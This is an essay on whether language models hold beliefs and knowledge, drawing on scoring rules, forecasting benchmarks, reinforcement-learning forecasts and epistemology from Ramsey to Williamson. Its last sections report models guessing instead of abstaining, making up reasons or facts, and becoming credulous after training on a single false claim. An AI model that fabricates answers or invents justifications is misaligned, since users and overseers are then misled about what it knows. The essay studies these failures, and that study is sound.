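A good score requires the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, as well as honesty. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier penalty of 0.21. Another forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, says 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest. Her average penalty is only 0.09 because she can better tell which days will be wet.

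### Sydney at 0.6

Suppose that 60% of the passages in a model's training text that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney", and the other 40% with "Canberra". A model that gives Sydney 0.6 and Canberra 0.4 has an average loss on that word of

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

No other probabilities give a lower average loss. A model that gave Canberra 0.99, as a well-informed person might, would have an average loss of about 2.77, and pretraining would shift probability back towards Sydney.

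The same number gets a different score as a forecast about Australia. Sydney isn't the capital, so a credence of 0.6 that it is gets a Brier penalty of 0.36, while a credence of 0.01 gets 0.0001. The model with a credence of 0.6 forecasts the text correctly but is wrong about the world. Soru similarly complains that language models' estimates reflect how often nearly identical sentences occurred in the training text. Using a synonym or translating the question can therefore change the estimate, even though the facts haven't changed.

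Real texts give a model more context than six words. Suppose a quarter of the passages come from careful writers, who always name Canberra, while the rest name Sydney 80% of the time, so that Sydney still appears in 60% overall. A model that can tell the two groups apart gives Sydney a probability of almost 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second, which lowers its average loss from 0.67 to about 0.38. Over many subjects, keeping track of what is true should help such a model, since careful writers agree largely because they have checked the same facts.

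Training a network to predict text can reward it for representing the world, but its output is still a forecast of text. If a careless blog post contains the words "The capital of Australia is", the best forecast for the next word might give Sydney a probability of 0.8, even if the network represents Canberra as the capital.

### When raters look things up

Later training changes what the model's probabilities represent. If raters mark down "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the model learns to answer "Canberra" even if most of its training text names Sydney. Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that this makes little difference in principle, because the model still captures which words tend to follow which, with a slight tilt towards words that users and raters would approve of.

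That description is fair if the raters mark the answers they like. But if the raters look the answers up, or an automatic check replaces the raters, the model's success depends on the world as well as on what people write, as it could in the case of the bats.

Rewarding right answers is not a proper scoring rule for a model's probabilities. Suppose that, given the model's information, the answer to an obscure question is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If the model always says A, it is right 70% of the time. If it says A in 70% of runs and B in 30%, it is right only 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time. The reward so pushes the probability of saying A towards 1. After such training, a probability near 1 indicates that the model will reliably give this answer, but the answer may be much less likely than that to be right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice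 questions closely matched its accuracy before this stage of training and matched it less well afterwards.

The model can also state its uncertainty in words, for example by writing "70%". That figure is a claim about whether the answer is correct, unlike the probability of the tokens that express the answer. Developers can score the figure against the facts with a proper scoring rule and train the model on the result. On the view that belief is a forecast, the stated figure is a natural candidate for the credence of a model trained this way.

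### Questions without answers yet

Forecasts of future events are a good test of whether a model's stated probability is about the world. If a question resolves after the model's training data ends, the model cannot reproduce how often its training texts give the right answer, because none of them report the outcome.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a system that lets a language model search for evidence before it gives a probability. The system answered 400 questions dated October and November 2025 from ForecastBench, a public test. Half came from prediction markets and similar sites, and half were about data series such as share prices. The comparison included three systems from the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard in April 2026 and a baseline without a language model. The baseline used the crowd's forecast for market questions and historical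 frequencies for the rest.

Murphy converts the average Brier penalty into an index on which 100 is perfect and answering 0.5 every time scores 50. His system scored 73.3 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 69.9 for the baseline. None of the other three systems was clearly better than the baseline overall.

Nearly all of the system's reliable advantage was on the data questions, where it scored 62.7 and the baseline scored 58.3. On the market questions it led by 2.3 points, which could be chance, and all the systems had seen the crowd's forecast. These results are therefore no evidence that a language model can forecast better than a crowd without seeing the crowd's forecast. Murphy also ran the tests after the events had happened, with filters to keep out later information. A check found such information in 1.5% of the search results that passed the filters.

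Still, the scores on the data questions are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's probabilities are only about text. Nobody had written down the outcomes at the time of the forecasts, and historical frequencies alone predicted them less well.

### "All it does is predict"

Shanahan's main objection concerns the bare model, before anyone builds a chatbot or an agent around it. If we type "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it may continue with "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, we have really asked which words are likely to follow ours, given how people write, and not who walked on the Moon. The model does the same thing when it continues a sentence about Frodo Baggins with "the Shire", even though we regard one answer as a fact about the Moon and the other as a fact about a novel.

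Shanahan argues that even if a model knows that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", this is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. When a model predicts that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", there isn't even a proposition like that for it to know.

He is right that these are different things, but the example doesn't show that a system which predicts words must lack beliefs about countries. A person who can finish the nursery rhyme may also know where Burundi is. The question is whether a model has to rely on that kind of factual knowledge to predict words well.

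Working out what is true sometimes helps a network predict text. Few texts contain the sum 3,417 + 2,896, so the best way to predict the digits after the equals sign is to add the numbers and get 6,313. Training rewards only the prediction, but a network that learns to add would do better than one that memorises common sums. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is another example. Concluding from the training goal alone that a network has no beliefs is the redescription fallacy.

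Shanahan considers this reply and grants that training might find mechanisms we would be tempted to call knowledge or belief. But he denies that anything inside a bare model could be sensitive to whether its sentences are true, because the model has no access to a world against which to check them. He thinks a system can have beliefs about the world only if it has a general ability to update on evidence from the world. He is happy to say that a model "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

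The point about sensitivity seems too strong. The text a model learns from depends on the world in many ways, and a network that tracks those dependencies can end up with states that are right or wrong about Burundi. The point about evidence is better, because a model that isn't connected to anything can't discover that the border has moved. But the point applies much less to a current agent, which may run a command, see that it failed and change its plan. Shanahan locates belief, if there is any, in the whole system, and he doesn't rule out that a system built on a language model could have beliefs. The systems he had in mind in 2022 mostly answered questions.

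### How many steps to the wall

Some researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to build everything a machine knows out of predictions. A robot, for example, would predict its own sensor readings, which it can check without anyone's help.

An engineer might describe a robot's situation with hidden variables, such as which room it is in, and have the robot keep a probability for each room, since its sensors do not directly report the room. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002) showed in *Predictive Representations of State* that the situation can instead be described by predictions of what the robot would observe after certain series of actions. One prediction might be how likely the robot is to see a red door if it goes forward twice and turns left. They suggested that such descriptions may be easier to learn and depend less on the engineer having the right model of the surroundings.

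Robots also need predictions without a fixed number of steps, such as how far away a wall is. General value functions provide these. An ordinary value function estimates how much reward a program will collect if it behaves in a certain way, and a general one does the same for any signal the program can measure. Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, calls them forecasts and defines them like this:

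f(s) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c₍ₖ₋₁₎ + zₖ]

- s is the robot's present situation.
- E means the expected value, the average over what might happen, weighted by probability, if the robot behaves in the specified way from now on.
- c is a quantity that the robot adds up at each step while it behaves that way, with c₁ for the first step, c₂ for the second and so on.
- k is the step at which the behaviour ends, which may vary.
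- z is a final quantity, which the robot adds once, at step k.

Take the forecast "how many steps until I bump into something if I drive forward?" The behaviour is driving forward, and it ends with the bump. Every step should count once, so c = 1 and z = 1. If the bump comes at step 3, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and if it comes at step 5, the sum is 5. If the two are equally likely, then

f(s) = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4

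The same formula can express a probability. If c is always 0, and z is 1 when a basketball goes through the hoop and 0 when it misses, then f(s) is the probability of scoring from state s.

The robot can learn before it reaches the wall. Suppose it forecasts 4 steps, drives one, then sees the wall more clearly and forecasts 2 more. That makes 3 in total, so its first forecast was probably too high, and it lowers that forecast a little. It can also learn about driving to the wall while on its way somewhere else, if the routes overlap. The Horde architecture, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 2011, used this approach to train thousands of forecasts at once from a single stream of experience.

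The caching program with the two levers also made a forecast, but only of reward. If it instead forecast z, where z = 1 if food appears, its forecast would be about food and would stay correct after the food became worthless.

Ring also stacks forecasts on one another. His imaginary robot has a camera and a finger with a touch sensor. Its first forecast is whether it would feel something if it put out its finger. The second is what the first would be if the robot turned left. Repeating this gives a circle of twelve forecasts, like the numbers on a clock, about what the robot could touch in each direction. By the twelfth layer, the forecasts correspond roughly to walls, doorways, rooms and floor plans.

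Ring hopes that all knowledge takes the form of forecasts. "My keys are in my pocket" would mean that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel my keys. But his demonstration is a thought experiment in which he chose every forecast by hand and assumed a perfect learning method. It shows at most that forecasts could express this kind of knowledge, not how a robot would work out which of the endless possible forecasts are worth learning.

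### A collision alarm that is always late

Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, argue that if knowledge consists of forecasts, accuracy alone is not enough to measure it. They take accuracy to correspond to truth, but a random guess can be perfectly accurate at one moment. One would have to measure accuracy over a longer period, and nothing in the world determines which period or which situations should count.

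In one example, two programs learned to predict the angle of a robotic arm's elbow over roughly the next two and a half seconds. One program's output rose and fell before the angle did. The other's output just followed the angle, so it predicted nothing, yet it had the lower error.

A forecaster can have the better average score and still be less useful. In an invented example, a robot hits a wall once and comes free once in twenty seconds. One alarm always forecasts that the bumper reading will stay the same in the next second. It is wrong twice, for a total Brier penalty of 2. A second alarm gives contact a probability of 0.6 before every second of contact and 0.4 before every other second. Its penalty is 0.16 each time, or 3.2 in total. The first alarm scores better, but it reports the collision only after the robot has hit the wall. The second alarm would have let the robot brake in time.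 The average score doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every second the same weight, while only the moment of collision mattered here.

*What's a Good Prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) describes an agent in the video game Minecraft that moved around a square pen and learned to forecast whether it could touch a wall by reaching out, much like Ring's robot. One version used pixels from its view of the room. The other had a single input that never changed, so it could do little more than store whether the agent had just touched something. The second version looked better on the researchers' error measure.

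Kearney and colleagues then had the agent learn to predict what it could touch after turning left or right, using one or the other of these forecasts as the target. When the target was the uninformative forecast, the agent expected a wall on its left even as it turned away from the wall. This failure barely showed in the error measure, and the researchers could see it only because the room was simple enough for them to know the right answers.

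They suggest looking at how the program learns as well as how well it scores. Their measure is high for inputs that a forecast relies on heavily and whose weights no longer need large corrections, and it separated the useful forecasts from the useless ones. It gives more information than an error score about why a forecast succeeds, which a representationalist would also want to know. But the trouble in Minecraft was discovered when another part of the system had to use the forecast. That suggests that a forecast's accuracy matters to knowledge mainly where something depends on the forecast.

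### Probabilities without a believer

Many machines make forecasts but don't plausibly have beliefs. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a method that simplifies a situation and turns the result into a number. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure they presumably got by looking up how often women with her genetic mutation get it. A different method might have given a different number. Höltgen adds that a simple machine could take measurements, calculate probabilities and use them to make decisions without giving us any reason to credit it with degrees of belief.

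A garden sprinkler that stays off when its barometer implies a 70% chance of rain acts on a forecast, and that forecast can be well calibrated. But the sprinkler can use the forecast only to control watering, and it can't combine it with other information, such as that the barometer is broken. Stich found the same limits in a grammar rule. If these limits are what separate the sprinkler from a believer, then being scorable as a forecast is at most part of what makes a state a belief.

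Some beliefs are also hard to score. A forecast can be about the past, since Höltgen requires only that the predictor not have the answer. Historians can score a guess about who wrote an anonymous letter if a signed copy turns up. But someone can believe that Julius Caesar had breakfast on the day he crossed the Rubicon, and no evidence will ever turn up to show whether he did.

Ring thinks that forecasts might one day represent even facts about ancient Rome, presumably by predicting what one would read in a book or hear from a historian. But such forecasts seem to be about something other than what the belief is about. The belief that Caesar crossed the Rubicon is about Caesar, and it would be false if he hadn't, even if every book said he had. A forecast about books has the same defect as the model that gave Sydney 0.6, since it can be perfectly accurate while the belief it is supposed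 to capture is false.

A credence of 0.1 that a certain distant digit of pi is 7 can be scored once someone calculates the digit. It is less clear how to score belief in a conjecture that nobody ever proves or refutes. "Someone will prove it by 2050" is a forecast, but a mathematician can believe the conjecture and still bet heavily against a proof by then.

Moral beliefs are even harder to treat as forecasts. Someone who believes that slavery was wrong in ancient Rome isn't predicting what the Romans would have said or what a survey would find today. A defender of the forecast view could hold that moral judgements aren't beliefs, as some philosophers do on other grounds. Otherwise, she has to limit the view to beliefs whose truth would affect what someone could observe.

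### A forecast nobody uses

For the pragmatists, a belief is something on which one is prepared to act. A forecast can be excellent without meeting this condition. For example, a screen in an empty office may show a 30% chance of rain all weekend without affecting what anything does.

A forecast alone doesn't determine what a person should do. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day lowers a person's happiness by 1 unit, and getting wet without one lowers it by 3. This person should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%, so they should take it if the forecast is 30%. Someone who minds the two outcomes equally should take it only above 50%, so at 30% they should leave it at home. If the forecasts are calibrated, each person will do better in the long run with their own threshold than with any other. The forecast supplies the part of the decision that doesn't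 depend on what a person wants. Stalnaker and Ramsey assign this part to belief, but a forecast plays it only in someone who also wants something.

A bare language model's probabilities guide only the choice of the next token. Agents are a better case because their probabilities can also guide other actions, though how far models act on the probabilities they state varies a good deal by model and task. In Murphy's forecasting system, the model records its current probability, the evidence on both sides and the open questions after each search, and this record goes into the prompt for the next step. With the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 3 points on the index and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 2, while GPT-5.4 gained nothing. Murphy thinks the record may have led to better searches but couldn't test this. If it did, the estimates and open questions influenced what the system searched for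 next.

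## When a true output is knowledge

A language model can give a correct answer by luck. Suppose someone asks it for the capital of France and the day of the week on which a minor Danish painter was born. It answers "Paris" and "Thursday", and both are correct. But the model was never trained on any text about the painter's birth. It outputs "Thursday" whenever it lacks a date, so it gets such questions right about one time in seven.

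If the model knows anything, it knows the first answer and only guessed the second. But it gives both answers every time, and it would put "Thursday" into a biography of the painter as readily as it would leave Paris out of an itinerary. So the second answer passes several of the tests for belief.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a common test that ignores this difference. Since 2019, many computer scientists have credited a model with knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". A model can pass this test and still name Hamburg when the sentence is worded differently.

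### Justification and luck

A few philosophers think knowledge is just true belief. Crispin Sartwell defended this view in 1992, arguing that a lucky guess isn't knowledge because it isn't a belief. On his view, a belief has to belong to a system of related beliefs. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a strict test, in which the model must also believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it. No person could pass, since anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem. Their looser version, based on J. L. Austin, requires the model to believe only most of the relevant consequences.

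"Thursday" still meets the looser version if the model also says that the painter wasn't born at the weekend. Most philosophers therefore require something more, traditionally a justification. Mary knows that there are five oranges on the table because she counted them. A model could justify "Paris" by citing a source, or researchers could trace the answer back to texts in its training data. The model has no similar justification for "Thursday". It might make up a reason if asked, but it wouldn't have based its answer on that reason.

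In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief can still be true by luck. In a well-known example of this kind, a man mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because a real sheep is standing there out of sight. Models that search the web can easily end up in the same position. An assistant might read on an old page that a shop closes at six. The shop has since changed its closing time to seven and, this morning, back to six.

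Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a belief must track the truth to count as knowledge, which means in part that the person wouldn't hold it if it were false. If the capital of France had been Lyon all along, nearly every text would say so, and training would have produced the answer "Lyon". If the painter had been born on a Friday, the model would still output "Thursday". Nozick's condition separates the two answers well, but "Paris" meets it only because of how training works. If France moved its capital tomorrow, the weights would stay the same, and the model would keep answering "Paris" until someone retrained it or gave it the news.

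### Ramsey's three conditions

In a short 1929 note, Frank Ramsey wrote that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, describes this as an early version of the theory that David Armstrong and Alvin Goldman made famous some forty years later. Tang explains in a footnote that Ramsey meant only practical certainty. The process may be fallible, as long as it leads to the truth in the overwhelming majority of cases.

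The answer "Paris" meets all three conditions if the model keeps giving it when challenged and is nearly always right about capitals. The answer "Thursday" is true, and the model may be equally confident in it, but the process that produced it gives the wrong day six times out of seven.

Ramsey reached this view from his pragmatism. He thought beliefs guide action well when they are true, and that when we call a belief reasonable, we are praising the habit that produced it for usually leading to truth. The believer doesn't have to know that the habit is reliable, which makes the theory easier to apply to machines than one that requires the believer to have reasons.

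Identifying the process that produced an answer is harder. Suppose the model is right about 99% of capitals but only 60% of everything people ask it. The process that produced "Paris" can be described as answering questions about capitals or as answering questions in general, and reliabilists have no agreed rule for choosing between such descriptions. With a model, researchers can at least investigate whether the same computations produce "Paris" and "Thursday".

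Reliability also depends on which cases we count. Ramsey said that if someone always infers that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, the best confidence for her to have in that conclusion is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Tang points out that even if most are, the unwholesome ones might be invisible, so that she only ever saw the harmless few and her inference was wrong every time. Similarly, a high score on a published test is weak evidence of a model's reliability if its users ask about other things.

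Ramsey's remark about toadstools amounts to a demand for calibration, which a forecaster can meet by giving the long-run average every day. Tang's own account therefore requires that claims with the same grounds be true about as often as the degree of belief implies, and that the believer have no fuller grounds that would give a different figure. A model that has read about Paris thousands of times has fuller grounds for an answer about Paris than its overall accuracy, so a credence of 60% in that answer would be unjustified, even if 60% of all its answers are right.

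### Credit for getting it right

Virtue theorists such as Linda Zagzebski require, for knowledge, that a believer reach the truth because of an intellectual virtue, like care with evidence. In one of her examples, a conscientious judge convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Then someone secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person. He did everything well, but he deserves no credit for the right result.

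For a language model, Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that truthfulness must be the only reason the model holds the belief. A model that answers "Paris" because the user has just said "Paris" would not meet this condition, even though the answer is right. Nobody yet has a general test for this, but Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers might find different mechanisms for recalling a fact and for guessing one.

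Timothy Williamson thinks we should explain belief in terms of knowledge, which he takes to be the more basic notion, rather than define knowledge by adding conditions to belief. On this "knowledge-first" view, to believe something is roughly to treat it as if one knew it. Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", and report that nobody has found such a component. This reading is loose, because Williamson's claim is about which notion explains the other, not about storage. His claim suggests a different experiment, which is to look for a state that a model is in when it knows an answer but not when it merely produces one.

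### From Ramsey's rules to Ryle's skills

Models also seem to know how to do things, such as write a sonnet. Perhaps answering "Paris" is another such skill, and the model doesn't know any facts.

The distinction between knowing how and knowing that is usually credited to Gilbert Ryle, who set it out in 1945. *Frank Ramsey's Anti-Intellectualism* (Marouzi, 2024) traces it back to Ramsey, who compared a judgement to a map of our surroundings by which we steer. Ramsey concluded that "All men are mortal" is instead a rule to regard anyone we meet as mortal, because it covers infinitely many cases and nobody could take in an infinite map.

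In 1937 Margaret MacDonald concluded from this that knowing a proposition means having found out that it is true, while knowing a rule means understanding it and being able to apply it. Ryle later defended the same distinction without mentioning her or Ramsey. In his copy of Ramsey's essays, he had underlined almost every remark about rules and put a cross beside each one, his usual sign of dislike. Marouzi suggests that MacDonald may have changed Ryle's mind.

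Ryle argued that knowing how can't be reduced to knowing that. His opponents held that to act intelligently, one must first consider some propositions. But one can consider propositions intelligently or stupidly, so doing it intelligently would require considering further propositions first, and so on without end. Carroll's tortoise exploits the same regress. Some philosophers, including Williamson, still disagree with Ryle's conclusion.

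Shanahan thinks the bare language model has a skill, continuing sequences of words, and that calling this skill knowledge of the world is a category mistake. But an example of Ramsey's makes skill and factual knowledge harder to separate. Ramsey knew that the Cambridge Union was in Bridge Street, though he hardly ever thought so in words and mostly showed it by turning that way when he wanted a book from the library. His knowing *that* the Union was there seems to have consisted largely in knowing *how* to get there, how to direct a stranger and so on. A dispositionalist will say the same of all factual knowledge.

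If so, knowing that is a set of abilities too. The distinction survives because these abilities depend on a particular proposition being true.

If France moved its capital to Lyon overnight, the model could still do everything it did before, just as fluently. But it would no longer know where the capital is, and its itineraries would start to contain errors.

The two kinds of knowledge can also produce the same word. A model that answers "Paris" only in quizzes has a narrow verbal skill, but if it also uses the fact in planning and corrects users who deny it, it has the range of abilities we expect of someone who knows it. GPT-3's knowledge of facts about invented celebrities was closer to the first kind, since it could use them in only one direction.

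### Truth as the standard of belief

Nearly all philosophers accept that whoever knows something also believes it. So if language models know that Paris is the capital of France, they have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call this the easiest argument for beliefs in these models, but they think it is too simple. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. We may learn from a language model in the same way, without the model knowing anything.

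They grant for the sake of argument that a model's inner states represent the world. But that doesn't make the states beliefs, because imagining represents the world too. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant can imagine that she is without making a mistake, but if she believes it, her belief is defective simply because it is false, however much it helps her confidence in the kitchen. They argue that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.

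What standard a model's states have depends on what they are supposed to do, and for Hofweber and colleagues this depends on training:

- **Pretraining on ordinary text** doesn't supply the standard of truth. The states are supposed to help predict the text, and a false state that does so is doing its job. This holds even if the model builds an inner model of the world, because a simpler, inaccurate one might predict the text better.
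- **Training on human ratings** can supply it if the raters reward truthfulness, since the states then have a second job.
- **Connecting the model to a camera** can supply it if the images affect the model's states as perception affects ours.
- **Pretraining on text chosen for its truth** may supply it. Text that merely happens to be true doesn't, because truth is then no part of what the states are for.

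They raise the objection to their own proposal that raters reward what they believe to be true, and a camera shows only how things look. Automatic checks are a better case than either, because whether a program runs doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

The argument about pretraining may also rule out too much, as Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution suggests. If human beliefs can have the function of being true even though evolution selected brains for reproduction, a pretrained model's states can have that function too, wherever they helped to predict text by tracking the facts.

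The last item on the list also has an odd consequence. Two developers could train on the same text, one because it was true and the other because it was cheap, and end up with identical weights. Only the first developer's model would have a claim to beliefs. A dispositionalist would find this absurd, since the two models would behave identically in every situation.

Hofweber and colleagues think that if a model has beliefs, they ought to be consistent. They think a pretrained model, like a toaster, can't be irrational because no norms of rationality apply to it. It is supposed to learn from text full of contradictions, so it shouldn't be required to avoid them. A model trained for truthfulness should avoid them, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true.

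They also propose a way to measure a model's credence in p. One asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing (A) and all the ways of disagreeing (D):

credence in p = A / (A + D)

If a model agrees with probability 0.7, disagrees with probability 0.1 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. The measure works for any proposition but, as they acknowledge, not for a model that lies. It may also be least reliable for the models they consider most likely to have beliefs, because rewarding right answers pushes a model's probabilities towards 0 and 1.

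### Does a believer need to be bound by norms?

Camila Hernandez Flowerman draws a broader conclusion from the same literature. She argues that, on some widely held views of belief, language models can't have beliefs because of their structure. She distinguishes three kinds of view. On the first, belief has no norm. On the second, mere constitutivism, belief has a norm such as truth, but only in a trivial or conceptual sense, as part of what we mean by "belief". On the third, normativism, the norm has real authority over believers. If either of the last two is right, she argues, language models have no beliefs or intentions.

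Normativism in particular would cause trouble. If a believer ought to believe only what is true, this "ought" must apply to someone. A training program adjusts a network's weights, and it seems strange to say that the network has failed in a duty when it gets Australia's capital wrong.

Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, rejects the premise that belief has norms of its own. He accepts that people sometimes ought to adopt or avoid certain beliefs, but says this always follows from more general values, such as moral or personal ones. Anyone who agrees still has to explain why a false belief seems defective when a false imagining doesn't. One explanation, from Ramsey's pragmatism, is that we act on our beliefs and usually fail to get what we want if they are false.

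The best reply to mere constitutivism, though, accepts the premise. If the norm only defines what sort of state a belief is, then a state can meet it by having the right function, and Hofweber and colleagues have described how training might give a state that function. Normativists require more than this, but dogs and babies can't recognise a duty to believe the truth either. If a dog can believe that its owner is at the door, belief doesn't require recognising the norm. A normativist could reply that dogs have no beliefs, but that would make the argument much less interesting as a claim about machines.

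### Telling knowledge from guesses

Knowing something doesn't obviously require knowing that one knows it. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man who thinks he is guessing when he gives the date of Elizabeth I's death. He gets it right because he learned it at school, though he has forgotten learning it. Under Ramsey's condition of certainty, he doesn't know the date, but he could count as knowing it under a theory that required only truth and reliability. In practice, users care a good deal about whether a model can tell an answer it knows, such as "Paris", from a guess, such as "Thursday".

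In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could often judge whether their own proposed answers were correct, giving reasonably well-calibrated probabilities. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The models could do this for new kinds of question too, though with worse calibration. They gave higher probabilities when the prompt contained a relevant document, so in Tang's terms their confidence responded to their grounds.

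In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. Internal features that favour declining are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, and the model answers that he played basketball. Given an invented name, Michael Batkin, it replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers suppressed the same features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

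Virtue theorists need this sort of difference between recall and guessing, and it resembles the state that the knowledge-first view suggests looking for. But the mechanism responds to whether the name is familiar, and a model can recognise a name without having the fact. It may recognise a researcher's name, stop declining to answer, and then credit him with a paper he didn't write.

Scoring makes this worse. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that models make things up partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under such a rule, even a one-in-seven guess is worth making. If a wrong answer cost three points, a model should answer only when its confidence was above 75%, because

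0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly more right answers, so it would score higher on a test that counted only those. A reliabilist would rate the newer model much higher, because it is right 46% of the time when it answers, against 24% for o4-mini. Even 46% is far too low to meet Ramsey's standard of reliability, so a right answer to one of these questions would rarely count as knowledge unless a more reliable process had produced it.

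A model's belief is justified only if its confidence responds properly to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found high confidence and accuracy when models received true, relevant evidence. Conflicting evidence led to inconsistent responses, and irrelevant evidence lowered confidence and accuracy, although it should have made no difference. A pragmatist would also want the model to act on its confidence. The models that kept answering under heavy penalties when they should have abstained failed to do this.

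A model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know can also be fragile. After training on a single false claim, Sutradhar and Roger's models became much more likely to believe in invented minerals, rivers and treaties, though a test of true facts would not have detected the problem. Under Nozick's condition, which depends on what a model would say if a thing did not exist, even the models' correct answers about real minerals had become less like knowledge.
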